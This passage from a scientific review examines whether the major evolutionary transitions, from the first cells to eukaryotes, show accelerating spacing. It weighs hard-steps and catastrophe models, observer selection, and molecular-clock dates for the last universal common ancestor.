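Merging entries removes short intervals from the early part of the list. Protocells, chromosomes and the genetic code all appeared before the last common ancestor of living cells. If they appeared close together, that is evidence against acceleration, because an accelerating series should have its longest intervals at the start. The eukaryotic cell and sex also appeared close together, followed by a long interval. Szathmáry merged chromosomes with protocells and sex with the eukaryotic cell, which makes the list look more like an accelerating one, although this was not his purpose.

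Dropping language has the opposite effect. On the provisional dates, language is the only event of the last 100 Myr, so removing it also removes the short final interval. Counting repeated origins of the other transitions could add more recent dates, but a list that counts only the first event of each type would end with insect societies and offer little support for the idea that the series is converging on the present century.

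New entries divide long gaps in the list. Mills and colleagues say that the main lineage of plastids arose before 1.03 Ga, which probably places it between the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes and the first animals. The nervous system falls between animals and insect societies, but closer to the animals. Cambrian animals already had eyes and complex behavior, so nervous systems must be more than 500 Myr old. Adding them therefore creates a fairly short interval followed by a much longer one, which again counts against steady acceleration.

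### Is a flexible rule better than hand-picking?

Currie (2019) makes a case for the rule in *Mass extinctions as major transitions*. He argues that the traditional list is not arbitrary, because it comes from a theory about what evolution needs in order to work. An event is major if it changes one of those requirements, for example by changing how inheritance works. Researchers in this tradition care how a transition could have happened, and its exact date is largely irrelevant to them. They are therefore unlikely to choose events because the dates fit a curve.

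Herron compared eight published lists of major transitions, including his own. Despite their disagreements, all eight included eukaryotes, multicellularity and societies with sterile castes. None of the competing criteria would count a social network such as Facebook as a major transition.

The case against the rule is that it still leaves too much choice. Currie himself says that what counts as major depends on the question, and that mass extinctions are major for someone studying the fossil record. He also doubts that the transitions on the traditional list share a single explanation, as they had seemed to. Some philosophers have given up on a uniform category and prefer to speak of turning points. There are published arguments both for including chromosomes, the genetic code, sex, plastids, the nervous system and language, and for leaving each out or merging it with another transition.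 Even with only these six, someone free to decide on each separately could draw up 64 different lists, and with so few events, some of these lists would probably show acceleration by chance.

A rule is still better than hand-picking because people have to give reasons that others can check. The entries don't need a common cause, only a test for inclusion that ignores their dates. But an analyst who picks entries from several lists after seeing how they change the intervals loses this advantage. It is safer to use each published list whole and look for a result that holds on all of them. Only protocells, eukaryotic cells, multicellularity and societies with sterile castes appear on all four lists in the table, and four dates give only three intervals.

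## Even, clustered and accelerating spacing, and what could cause each

A series of events accelerates if the intervals between them shrink. Take *n* events with dates *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t<sub>n</sub>*, oldest first and counted forward from some starting point. They give *n* − 1 intervals and *n* − 2 interval ratios:

*d<sub>i</sub>* = *t*<sub>*i*+1</sub> − *t<sub>i</sub>*

*r<sub>i</sub>* = *d*<sub>*i*+1</sub> / *d<sub>i</sub>*

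A ratio below one means that an interval was shorter than the one before it. Four events give three intervals and only two ratios.

A series accelerates in a weak sense if most of its intervals are shorter than the one before. A singularity sequence has to accelerate in a stricter sense, with the ratio of each interval to the one before always close to the same number *r*, which is less than one. The intervals still to come then add up to *d* × *r* / (1 − *r*), where *d* is the latest interval. For example, if the intervals so far are 1,200, 600 and 300 Myr, *r* is 1/2 and the series will end 300 Myr after the latest event.

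Weak acceleration need not converge on a date. For example, intervals of 1,200, 600, 400 and 300 Myr, which are 1,200 divided by one, two, three and four, get shorter each time. If that pattern continues, their total grows without limit, so events keep coming faster but never converge.

Chance complicates both definitions. In a constant-rate process, an event is equally likely in any million-year period, however long ago the last one happened. Each interval then has a one in three chance of being less than half as long as the one before, even though the rate is constant. If the expected interval halves after each event, each interval still has a one in three chance of being longer than the one before.

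### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 Gyr. This was odd, because the speed of evolution has no obvious connection with how fast a star burns its fuel. If intelligent life usually evolved in much less time than the Sun's lifetime, we would probably have appeared much earlier. Carter preferred the opposite explanation, that it usually takes far longer. Most planets would then never produce intelligent life, and any observers would find themselves on one of the rare planets where it evolved in time.

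He concluded that our evolution had included at least one hard step, a transition so improbable that its expected waiting time exceeds the habitable lifetime of the planet. Suppose that there were *n* hard steps, which had to happen in a fixed order within a habitable time *L*. Their expected spacing follows from a short argument:

1. If a step has a constant rate *λ*, the probability density of a wait of length *t* is *λe*<sup>−*λt*</sup>. For a hard step, *λL* is far below one, so the exponential factor stays close to one throughout the habitable period. The step is about as likely at one moment as at any other.
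2. Any set of *n* dates in the right order therefore has almost the same probability density, which is the product of the *n* rates.
3. Observers exist only on planets that completed all the steps. Among those planets the rates cancel out, and the dates behave like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *L* and then numbered from left to right.
4. The points cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces. No piece has any advantage over the others, so each has an average length of *L*/(*n* + 1).

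Step *k* therefore falls on average at *kL*/(*n* + 1), and the time left after the last step averages *L*/(*n* + 1). With four steps and *L* = 5.5 Gyr, the expected times are 1.1, 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4 Gyr after the start, with 1.1 Gyr left over. If Earth became habitable at 4.4 Ga, the expected dates are 3.3, 2.2, 1.1 and 0 Ga (the present).

These averages don't depend on how hard each step is, as long as all the steps are hard. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this in 1998 with someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where the person opens all five in time, the two easy locks take about their usual time. The third takes 0.20 hours on average, and the last two take 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times as hard as the other. The time left over also averages 0.24 hours.

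The model gives a rough estimate of the number of hard steps, because more steps should leave less time at the end. Carter originally thought Earth had about 5 Gyr left, which suggested one or two steps. Later climate research lowered the estimate of the remaining time to about 1 Gyr, and Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, raised his estimate to four to eight steps. The range is wide because a single leftover interval is weak evidence of the average.

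Even spacing on average does not mean that any one planet's history should look even. *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life* (2018) gives the probability density for the time *t* of step *k*:

*n*! / ((*k* − 1)! (*n* − *k*)!) × *t*<sup>*k*−1</sup> (*L* − *t*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup> / *L<sup>n</sup>*

In the example with four steps, this gives each date a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.1 Gyr, about as large as the expected spacing. The pieces also differ greatly in length. Pinelis (2019), in *Order statistics on the spacings between order statistics for the uniform distribution*, derives the expected length of each piece, from smallest to largest. For four steps in 5.5 Gyr, the smallest of the five pieces averages 0.22 Gyr and the largest 2.5 Gyr, so two hard steps can easily fall close together by chance.

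Supporters of the model sometimes point to the even spacing of the candidate steps. Carter's preferred list has cyanobacteria, eukaryotes, sex, animals and humans separated by about 0.6 to 1.3 Gyr, so the longest interval is only about twice the shortest. This is more even than the model predicts, since four random intervals would be that similar only about 4% of the time. Carter also chose the list partly because its spacing fitted, so the fit is not independent evidence.

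### How often intervals shrink by chance

When points fall at random on a line, swapping any two of the pieces gives an equally likely arrangement. Statisticians call such intervals exchangeable. The intervals of a constant-rate process are also exchangeable, because they are independent and have the same distribution. Pinelis notes that the pieces of the line have the same joint distribution as waiting times from such a process, once each waiting time is divided by their total.

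This gives a simple test. A set of *m* intervals can come in *m*! orders, all equally likely, and only one of them runs from longest to shortest. The probability of that order is therefore 1/*m*!, or 1/6 for three intervals and 1/24 for four. The table compares this probability with the one for an accelerating process, in which the expected interval halves each time.

| Number of intervals | Chance of a perfect run if nothing accelerates | Chance if the expected interval halves each time |
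|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 17% | 38% |
| 4 | 4% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 10% |

Three intervals, each shorter than the last, would be only weak evidence of acceleration, because that order is only a little over twice as likely under strong acceleration as under none. Any other order is also weak evidence against acceleration, because even a process that halves its expected interval each time usually produces one.

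The 1/*m*! rule also holds only if all the steps are hard or all have the same rate. If a few easy steps happened to follow several hard ones, the last intervals would be short without any general trend. The rule applies only to a list of steps fixed in advance.

Using the lengths of the intervals as well as their order would help, but not enough if the series is very short. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated how many intervals the best possible test needs to tell a constant rate from one that rises by a fixed factor with each event. They were modelling progress in AI research, but the same mathematics applies to any series of random events. To keep both kinds of error below 5%, the test needs five intervals if each expected interval is about 0.41 times the last, and nine if each is 0.76 times the last.

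These figures are optimistic because they require the tester to know the initial rate and the exact factor by which it might rise, and every date to be perfectly accurate. If the initial rate is unknown, Li and colleagues expect the test to need about 1.6 times as many intervals when the acceleration is gradual, though they have not proved this. If the factor is also unknown and could be arbitrarily close to one, no fixed number of intervals is enough.

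### What we can infer from steps we had to see

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) shows that if observers could not have existed without a transition, the fact that it took a billion years does not imply that such transitions usually take about that long. Its model covers the origins of life, eukaryotes, sex and intelligence. Each occurs at a constant rate once the previous one has happened, and has its own unknown expected waiting time *β<sub>i</sub>*.

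Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability for each possible value of the unknowns before seeing the data. It then gives more weight to values that make the data likely. Here the data are the observed waits *t<sub>i</sub>*, and the likelihood has to allow for the fact that we could only have seen a successful history:

Likelihood = ∏ (1/*β<sub>i</sub>*) *e*<sup>−*t<sub>i</sub>*/*β<sub>i</sub>*</sup> ÷ P(all *n* steps finish within *L*)

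As the steps become harder, the numerator and denominator of this fraction shrink in proportion, so the likelihood approaches *n*!/*L<sup>n</sup>* instead of falling to zero.

A case with one step shows the asymmetry. Suppose the step took 1 Gyr on a planet habitable for 5.2 Gyr. An expected wait of 0.1 Gyr fits badly, because the step should have happened long before. An expected wait of 1 Gyr fits best, but only about twice as well as a wait of a trillion years or longer. Such long waits would look almost impossible without the correction for selection. After the correction, the data rule out very easy steps but hardly distinguish a hard step from a far harder one.

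The prior therefore matters a great deal. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used a log-uniform prior, which gives the same probability to each tenfold range of waiting times. It ran from 10<sup>−14</sup> Gyr, about the time a fast bacterium takes to divide, to 10<sup>10</sup> Gyr. They set the upper limit so high because some transitions may have needed a particular combination of many changes, and each additional change with two options halves the odds of finding the right combination.

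Under the prior, there was an 18% probability that an Earth-like planet has more than a 1% chance of completing all four transitions in time. After the update, this probability fell to 0.03%, and there was an 89% probability that the chance is below one in 10<sup>24</sup>. If it is that low, we are probably alone in the observable universe.

That last figure mostly reflects the upper limit of the prior, since very long waits all fit the data about equally well. The milder conclusion that the steps were probably hard is more robust. In a version with three steps, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had to cap each expected wait at about 40 Gyr to get even a 10% probability that a planet's chance of success exceeds one in ten. When they assumed instead that the last two steps could not happen until there was enough oxygen, those steps looked easier, but there was still a more than 60% probability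 that the chance of success was below one in 10<sup>12</sup>.

Evidence that a transition had a second independent origin would be much more informative than an earlier date for it. If a transition has happened twice, an extremely long expected wait becomes implausible, because observers needed it to happen only once. The analysis leaves out multicellularity for this reason, since it evolved more than 40 times. Even dating eukaryotes to 3 Ga, by contrast, would not rule out an expected wait of over 1,000 Gyr.

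*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes Daniel Whitmire's objection to the correction for selection. He argues that we should judge evidence we already have as if we did not yet have it. Before looking, we would have thought life on Earth much more likely if life starts easily, so on his view finding it here is evidence that it does. This would be right if someone had picked Earth at random and then checked it for life, but we could not have found ourselves on a lifeless planet.

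A related proposal, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that it would reverse their result. They reject it as a basis for their analysis because it also favors almost any theory that posits enough observers, however strange.

*Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) raises a different objection. If the difficulty of each step varies at random from place to place, most observers should arise where unusually few steps were hard, rather than where many were hard and life got extremely lucky. The objection does not apply if chemistry and biology make a step, such as the origin of eukaryotes, about equally hard everywhere.

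None of this shows whether transitions have become more frequent. The Bayesian model gives every transition its own rate, so it can fit shrinking intervals as easily as even ones.

### Shrinking intervals when no step gets easier

Selection can also produce acceleration. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) added catastrophes to the hard-steps model. A planet moves to the next stage at a very low rate, and a catastrophe can send it back to an earlier one. As before, they looked only at planets that completed every step within the habitable time.

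Suppose that catastrophes able to undo a planet's evolutionary progress strike at rate *μ*. The probability that none strikes for a time *t* is *e*<sup>−*μt*</sup>, so long waits for the next step are rare among planets that reach it. With no other time limit, the waits on those planets would average about 1/*μ*, however improbable the step was.

In their main example, complex life was more vulnerable to catastrophes than simple life. Each of the six steps had an expected wait of 1,000 habitable lifetimes. There were no catastrophes during the first three waits. The risk then tripled from the fourth wait to the fifth, and tripled again from the fifth to the sixth.

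Several overall levels of risk were tried. If the highest rate is 20 catastrophes per habitable lifetime of 5.5 Gyr, the waits for the six steps average roughly 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.2 Gyr, with another 1.0 Gyr remaining at the end. The last steps come faster even though all six are equally improbable.

The speeding up comes from selection among planets, not from catastrophes that actually happened to them. A planet that loses a hard step has to repeat it, and hard steps rarely happen even once, so nearly all the successful planets avoided such a loss. An observer on one of them would see a history of accelerating progress with few major setbacks, while most other planets at the same stage would have lost their complex life before taking the next step.

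Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall expect the risk to rise because each new level of complexity is vulnerable to more kinds of catastrophe than the last. Any catastrophe that destroys all complex multicellular life also destroys all land vertebrates, and any that destroys all land vertebrates also destroys every large-brained lineage among them. This makes a rising risk plausible, but they chose the rates to illustrate the model rather than estimating them from the geological record. A rate of 20 per lifetime would mean one such catastrophe every 275 Myr on average.

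The same mechanism can cause clusters. If the first two steps leave life fragile and only the third makes it robust, all three happen in quick succession on successful planets. The remaining steps then spread out evenly over the rest of the habitable time. The Earth scientist Andrew Watson argued that the first three major transitions came too close together for more than one to have been hard. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall show that all three could have been hard if life remained easy to destroy until it had completed them.

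Evolutionary dead ends have a similar effect. If an early lineage could get stuck with an inferior genetic code, successful planets would tend to be those where a better code evolved quickly.

### Feedback between transitions

A singularity sequence is usually taken to show that progress speeds up further progress. Under this feedback hypothesis, each major transition speeds up the next. Sex is the clearest candidate for a transition that had this effect. Carter notes that evolution in large populations can go much faster once sex recombines genes.

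Nervous systems may have had a similar effect. According to *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, an animal with a basic nerve network can evolve several specialized ones. The hydra, a small relative of jellyfish, has three, each controlling a different movement. An animal that relied only on chemicals diffusing through its body would be unlikely to evolve anything comparable.

But opening up new possibilities doesn't necessarily mean evolution reaches them sooner. Animals reproduce much more slowly than bacteria and have far smaller populations, and both differences can slow evolution. *Evolvability Is Inevitable* also gives a reason not to assume that the capacity to evolve has increased. In its models, random drift alone can make lineages appear more evolvable on the whole, because the evolvable ones spread into a wider range of forms. Real evolvability can also rise when organisms colonize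 new niches, without selection for faster adaptation.

Even if feedback exists, it would produce strict acceleration only if every transition raised the rate by about the same factor, and there is no obvious reason why sex and multicellularity should have equal effects. A constant factor would still not allow an exact forecast. In the model of Li and colleagues, the uncertainty about the end date shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining. If the expected interval halves with each transition, the standard deviation of the end date is always about 58% of the expected remaining time, even for someone who knows the rates exactly.

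Feedback could also make later steps easier without noticeably changing their dates. Suppose that sex cut the expected wait for the next step from a trillion years to 50 billion. The wait would be twenty times shorter, but the step would still be hard, and its average timing on planets with observers would barely change. Feedback shows up in the intervals only if it makes later steps easy enough to happen within the habitable time.

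Counting how many lineages made a transition is one way to tell feedback from the catastrophe model. If feedback made later transitions easy, they should have happened in several lineages, whereas under the catastrophe model they stayed hard and only seem fast because of observer selection, so they should usually have happened once. Repeated origins would not prove feedback, because a transition could have been easy all along. A better test would compare related lineages with and without an earlier transition, for example by checking whether sexual lineages become multicellular sooner than asexual ones. Environmental gating, which Mills and colleagues favor, could also produce repeated origins, but these should follow a change in conditions such as a rise in oxygen.

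Insect societies could also help distinguish the catastrophe model from feedback. Humans did not need ants or termites to evolve, so our existence does not require those societies to have appeared by any particular date. The catastrophe model predicts shrinking intervals only for steps that were necessary for observers to evolve, whereas feedback should also speed up transitions in lineages that never led to an observer.

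## Dating the first cells, chromosomes and the genetic code

All living cells have a membrane, chromosomes and nearly the same genetic code. They presumably inherited these from the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), from which both bacteria and archaea descend, so the first three transitions on the 1995 list must have happened before LUCA. They could hardly have begun before Earth had liquid water, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues date the first oceans to between 4.4 and 4.2 Ga. Nobody can date the three transitions separately, but together they took no longer than the time between the first oceans and LUCA.

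Fossils cannot date the first cells, chromosomes and genetic code separately. A fossil can preserve the outline of a cell, but it does not show whether the cell's genes were joined into chromosomes or how the cell made proteins. There is also hardly any rock to search, because impacts and the movement of the crust recycled the rock from before 4.0 billion years ago (Westall, 2025, *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*). The Acasta gneiss in Canada, a rare survivor, is 4.02 billion years old and contains no trace of life. Molecular clocks cannot date the individual transitions either, because no known living lineage branched off before the genetic code was complete.

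### The evidence in the rocks

Signs of life are abundant in rocks from about 3.5 Ga onwards. They include stromatolites, layered rocks built by mats of microbes, and fossil cells from 3.45 Ga in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. Some microbes of that time already lived on sunlight and others on chemical reactions, so life must have begun well before then.

The next oldest candidates come from rocks at Isua in Greenland, which are 3.7 to 3.8 billion years old. Organisms take up light carbon slightly more readily than heavy carbon, so their remains usually contain less heavy carbon than other sources do. Carbon at Isua shows this pattern, but meteorites brought a great deal of organic carbon to the early Earth, and its composition overlaps with that of living things. Westall also found that microbes had burrowed into the Isua rocks recently, which could distort the measurements. Other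 researchers have described domes at Isua that look like stromatolites, but heat and pressure have badly deformed the rock. Westall considers each of these signs ambiguous, yet thinks it very likely that life existed by then, partly because it was so widespread and varied by 3.5 billion years ago.

The older claims are much weaker. A single 4.1-billion-year-old zircon crystal from Western Australia contains graphite with the same light carbon, and the same objections apply. The Nuvvuagittuq rocks in Quebec contain iron-rich filaments that may be fossil bacteria, but chemical reactions can produce similar shapes. The age of these rocks is also disputed. They could be as old as 4.3 Ga, though Westall thinks 3.7 Ga is more likely.

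### Molecular clocks for LUCA

The best-known date for LUCA comes from Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, who put it at about 4.2 Ga. LUCA is difficult to date because it normally sits at the root of the family tree, where errors from all the later branches accumulate and there is nothing older for comparison. They got around this with five pairs of genes that had duplicated before LUCA:

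1. A gene in some ancestor of LUCA was copied twice, and the two copies, A and B, took on different jobs.
2. LUCA had both copies and passed them on to bacteria and archaea.
3. In a family tree of all the A and B genes, the root is therefore the duplication. LUCA appears twice, once where the A genes of bacteria and archaea split and once where their B genes split.
4. Both points represent the same organism, so they must have the same age. The same goes for every later split between species that appears in both halves of the tree.

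This method, called cross-bracing, uses each fossil date at least twice, which makes it harder to mistake a fast rate over a short time for a slow rate over a long time. Moody and colleagues had 13 such calibrations. They set LUCA's minimum age at 2.95 Ga, the date of chemical signs of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, and its maximum at 4.51 Ga, their date for the Moon-forming collision, which would have sterilized the Earth. Two models of how rates vary dated LUCA to 4.33–4.18 Ga and 4.32–4.09 Ga. The study's composite range, 4.52–3.94 Ga, is a better guide to the uncertainty.

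The choice of genes can matter even more than the choice of model. *An estimate of the deepest branches of the tree of life* describes an earlier analysis that used 381 genes to date LUCA to 4.2–3.6 Ga. With only the genes for ribosomal proteins, the same approach gave about 7 Ga, long before the Earth formed.

*Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets* (Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more basic problem, which is that standard clocks assume proteins have always used the same 20 amino acids. When the genetic code gained a new one, proteins throughout the cell would have changed quickly to use it, and a standard clock counts this burst of change as a long stretch of time. In simulations where the code grew from 19 amino acids to 20, the standard method overestimated the age of the tree by 21% on average.

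Douglas and colleagues then turned to the synthetases, the enzymes that implement the genetic code by attaching each amino acid to the RNA molecule that carries it to the ribosome. Without a limit on their age, the standard method made the first synthetases at least 3 billion years older than the Earth. The bias that Douglas and colleagues found is real, but they have not yet found a way to correct it. Allowing for one late amino acid helped only slightly. Of the seven pairs of amino acids tested, four brought the age closer to the Earth's, by 3.7% at most, and two moved it further away. The test also supported three of the five pairs they had included as controls, expecting it to reject them.

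It is unclear how much this affects LUCA's estimated age. The impossible ages are for the first synthetases, and Douglas and colleagues took LUCA's age from earlier work. But two of the five gene pairs in the 2024 analysis are synthetases. Moody and colleagues got compatible dates when they left out each gene in turn, but this test would not reveal a bias that all five pairs share. Douglas and colleagues give two more reasons clocks may make early life look too old: the first organisms probably evolved faster than modern ones, and evolution often speeds up when lineages split.

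Newer estimates have nevertheless moved LUCA further back. Moody, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of metabolisms through Earth history and implications for biospheric evolution*, used a different set of genes and got 4.47 Ga, with a range of 4.52–4.35 Ga. Boden, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems*, got 4.39–4.38 Ga. They ruled out dates before 4.40 Ga, the age of the oldest evidence for liquid water, so their estimate is within 20 Myr of the limit. As in the dispute over the first animals, an estimate so close to its limit suggests that the genetic data conflict with the limit. Here the limit has a sound physical basis, so the molecular clock is more likely to be wrong.

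The Moon may also be younger than these studies assumed. Westall cites a recent reassessment that dates the Moon-forming collision to 4.36 Ga. If that date is right, LUCA must be younger than both of the newer central estimates, and even the 2024 range leaves between 30 and 270 Myr for everything that came before LUCA.

An earlier clock study by Holly Betts, Davide Pisani and colleagues put LUCA at about 3.9 Ga, as Inverse's *Ancestor of All Cellular Life on Earth Appeared Way Earlier* reported. A date of 4.2 Ga is a reasonable working figure, but 3.9 Ga is worth taking seriously because the known biases mostly make LUCA look too old.

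### The order of events before LUCA

All three transitions were over by the time of LUCA. Moody and colleagues compared the family trees of thousands of genes with the tree of species to estimate the probability that LUCA had each gene. They concluded that its genome was about 2.75 million bases long and coded for about 2,650 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria have. It also had a simple immune system, probably against viruses. Other estimates of its gene content are far smaller, but *The Landscape of the Emergence of Life* also describes a LUCA with DNA, ribosomes and 20 coded amino acids. A cell this complex is surprising so early, and the biologist Aaron Goldman told Quanta Magazine that the two main conclusions of Moody's 2024 study seem to conflict.

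Genes that duplicated before LUCA give some idea of what preceded it. One of the five pairs codes for two proteins that help the ribosome build other proteins. Another codes for proteins that help deliver new proteins to the cell membrane. If the single ancestor of each pair did similar work, cells already had membranes and a working genetic code before these genes duplicated.

Molecular clocks cannot reliably measure how much earlier the duplications happened. In these trees the duplication is the root, and Kay and colleagues left similar duplications out of their study of eukaryotes because the age of a root depends heavily on what researchers assume about it beforehand. For example, when Douglas and colleagues required the root of the synthetase tree to be younger than the Earth, they estimated that it was only slightly younger.

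To work out whether cells or chromosomes came first, biologists rely on models of what selection would favor. The most important is the stochastic corrector model of dividing compartments, which Szathmáry helped develop in the 1980s.

Suppose a protocell grows best with equal numbers of two genes, and starts with three copies of each. One gene copies itself faster, so when the protocell divides, it contains eight copies of the fast gene and four of the slow one. If each daughter receives six of the twelve at random, the average daughter has four fast genes and two slow ones, a worse mixture than its parent started with. But in 48% of divisions, one daughter gets three of each. If these balanced daughters grow fast enough, selection between protocells can make up for the competition inside them. This works best when each protocell contains few genes, there are many protocells, and genes do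 not move between them.

Even so, 3% of the daughters in this example get no copy of the slow gene. A chromosome prevents such losses, as the earlier example with ten genes showed. Chromosomes take longer to copy than single genes, which puts them at a disadvantage within the protocell, but Szathmáry reports that they can still spread in the model. Much of their advantage comes from reducing the damage done when protocells divide, which suggests that protocells came first. This argument only makes that order plausible, because no trace of the event survives to confirm it.

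The genetic code is harder to place. Szathmáry puts it after chromosomes, but Froese, Campos and colleagues (2018), in *Horizontal transfer of code fragments between protocells*, show that the code might not have needed chromosomes. They simulated protocells that began with random codes and repeatedly passed fragments of them to one another. Even without reproduction or selection, tens of thousands of transfers produced codes in which a copying mistake tended to substitute a chemically similar amino acid, as in the real code. The protocells never converged on one code, though, and after 100,000 transfers two protocells' codes still differed on average in 17 of the 64 triplets. The simulation also assumed that triplets already existed and that each protocell could adjust its code to resemble its neighbor's, which may be unrealistic for early chemistry.

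Biologists also disagree about which molecules translated the first genetic code. Douglas and colleagues think the protein synthetases evolved together with the code, which would mean that RNA and short proteins worked together from the start. *The Landscape of the Emergence of Life* instead interprets the ancestry of the same enzymes as evidence of an older system that may have used RNA alone.

### How the code grew

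The code probably began with fewer than 20 amino acids. In *Order of amino acid recruitment into the genetic code*, Wehbi, Wheeler and colleagues (2024) looked for the order in which the others joined. They identified 969 families of protein domains (parts of proteins that fold and evolve independently) that go back to LUCA. Some of these should have formed before the code was complete, and so should contain fewer of the amino acids that joined late. Wehbi and colleagues reconstructed the ancient sequences and compared them with domains that appeared after LUCA.

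Small amino acids were more common in the older domains. Valine was 12% more common than in the younger ones, whereas the bulky tryptophan was 35% less common. Histidine, cysteine and methionine seem to have joined the genetic code earlier than biologists had thought. Biologists had placed cysteine and methionine late partly because a 1950s experiment on the chemistry of the early Earth did not produce them, but the experiment included no sulfur, which both contain.

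*Molecular Complexity Constrained Early Amino Acid Recruitment into the Genetic Code* finds that chemically simple amino acids are enriched in LUCA's proteins. This is also consistent with simple amino acids joining the code early, but the finding relies on Wehbi and colleagues' data. *Chemical Evolution of Life on Earth* questions orders based on proteins and favors inferring the order from the layout of the code. The methods also give different positions for particular amino acids. Tryptophan is last in Wehbi and colleagues' order, but Douglas and colleagues find strong support for a code that had tryptophan before it had tyrosine.

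Wehbi and colleagues found that domains that had already duplicated before LUCA contained more tryptophan and tyrosine than other domains of LUCA's age. They had expected these older domains to contain even less of the amino acids that were added to the code late. The older domains may date from an earlier code that used different amino acids. Like the eukaryotic cell, the genetic code developed over a period, and neither the start nor the end of that period has been dated.

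### What this means for the spacing

The table gives the longest time that the three transitions could have taken together, for two dates of LUCA.

| Earliest possible start | LUCA at 4.2 Ga | LUCA at 3.9 Ga |
|---|---|---|
| 4.40 Ga, oldest evidence for liquid water | 200 Myr | 500 Myr |
| 4.34 Ga, habitable oceans soon after a late Moon-forming collision | 140 Myr | 440 Myr |
| 4.2 Ga, latest date for the first oceans | None | 300 Myr |

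If the three transitions occurred within 200 Myr, the two intervals between them average at most 100 Myr. If they occurred within 500 Myr, the average is at most 250 Myr. Either interval could be much shorter, and nobody knows which was longer, so they cannot be used to tell whether the pace was rising or falling within this period.

The interval between LUCA and the next transition was at least twice as long as any before it. That transition could have started no earlier than about 2.9 Ga, when the lineage of the eukaryotic host cell split from its nearest known relatives. This was 1.3 Gyr after LUCA if LUCA lived at 4.2 Ga, and 1.0 Gyr after it if LUCA lived at 3.9 Ga. The comparison holds even for the later date, which makes the upper bound on the earlier intervals two and a half times as long.

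This holds for all four lists compared earlier, since each has at least two entries from before LUCA. Each therefore starts with a short interval followed by a long one, the opposite of a steadily accelerating series. The result depends on the clocks, because the accepted fossils show only that cells existed by 3.5 Ga. Without a clock, the code could have taken up to 900 Myr to appear.

### Does an early start mean an easy one?

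Some researchers conclude from LUCA's early date that life starts easily on planets like ours. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) calculates that, if LUCA lived 4.2 Ga, the odds favor a fast origin over a slow one by at least nine to one. According to the paper, however, the date may be wrong, and life could still be rare if few planets resemble the early Earth.

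The usual reply is that observers need billions of years of evolution after life begins, so they tend to find an early start on their own planet even if life hardly ever starts elsewhere. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) gives a formula that separates the evidence in the date from the evidence in the fact that life exists. By that formula, an origin 200 Myr after the first oceans is about eight times as likely under the most favorable rate as under an extremely low one. If the origin took 500 Myr, the ratio falls to about three. An early start is therefore modest evidence that life begins easily, and its strength depends on the disputed date of LUCA.

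The early appearance of the first cells, chromosomes and the genetic code together is harder to explain by observer selection than the early origin of life alone. If there were six hard steps in a habitable period of 5.5 Gyr, including these three, all three would fall within the first 500 Myr only about 1% of the time, and within the first 200 Myr less than 0.1% of the time. At least one of them was probably not hard, unless the fragility of early life explains the cluster, as in Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's model.

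## Dating the eukaryotic cell and sex

The first three transitions came so close together that nobody can date them separately. The eukaryotic cell is hard to date because that one transition took so long. More than a billion years passed between the host lineage's split from its nearest known relatives, at 3.05–2.79 Ga, and the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA), at 1.80–1.67 Ga. Every known living eukaryote descends from LECA, so no known lineage from the intervening period survives to show which features came first.

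### How duplicated genes date a stem

Kay and colleagues first built a family tree of bacteria, archaea and eukaryotes from 62 genes and dated it with 18 fossil calibrations. Eukaryotes appear in the tree twice because they inherited some of these genes from the archaeal host and others from the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. As in the work on LUCA, the team required each split between two eukaryotes to have the same age in both places.

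This tree dates the two ends of each stem but nothing in between. Genes that duplicated along the stem help fill that gap. Alpha- and beta-tubulin, for example, are the building blocks of the hollow rods that pull chromosomes apart when a eukaryotic cell divides. LECA had both, and they are similar because their genes began as copies of one gene. The differences accumulated within each kind since LECA show roughly how fast the genes change. At that rate, the larger differences between the two kinds show how long before LECA the original gene duplicated, placing the duplication at 2.47–1.92 Ga.

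A single gene is too short to give a precise date, so Kay and colleagues used the ages from the large tree as starting assumptions for the single-gene trees. They dated 135 of these, 95 for genes from archaea and 40 for genes from bacteria. A gene duplication gives a maximum age for any function that only one of the copies has, since the copy had to exist first. The method doesn't work for genes without prokaryotic relatives, including many that code for the pores in the nuclear membrane.

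Because no branch point marks when the bacterium that became the mitochondrion entered its host, Kay and colleagues inferred the date from gene duplications, which are far more common in eukaryotes than in prokaryotes. The bacterial lineage split from its nearest known relatives at 2.37–2.13 Ga, and its genes began to accumulate duplicates soon afterwards, at about 2.2 Ga. Some of the earliest duplicated genes help bring proteins into the mitochondrion, and others now repair DNA in the nucleus. Both functions suggest that the bacterium was already living inside a host.

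### Which came first, complexity or mitochondria?

By this timetable, the host was complex before it had mitochondria. Of the duplications in genes from archaea, 85% happened before 2.2 Ga.

| Part of the cell | Age of relevant duplications |
|---|---|
| Internal skeleton | From about 2.8 Ga |
| Membranes that make and transport proteins and fats | 2.90–2.61 Ga for one of the oldest genes |
| Separate enzymes for making different kinds of RNA, now in the nucleus | 2.91–2.34 Ga |
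| Compartments that digest food and waste | From about 2.4 Ga |
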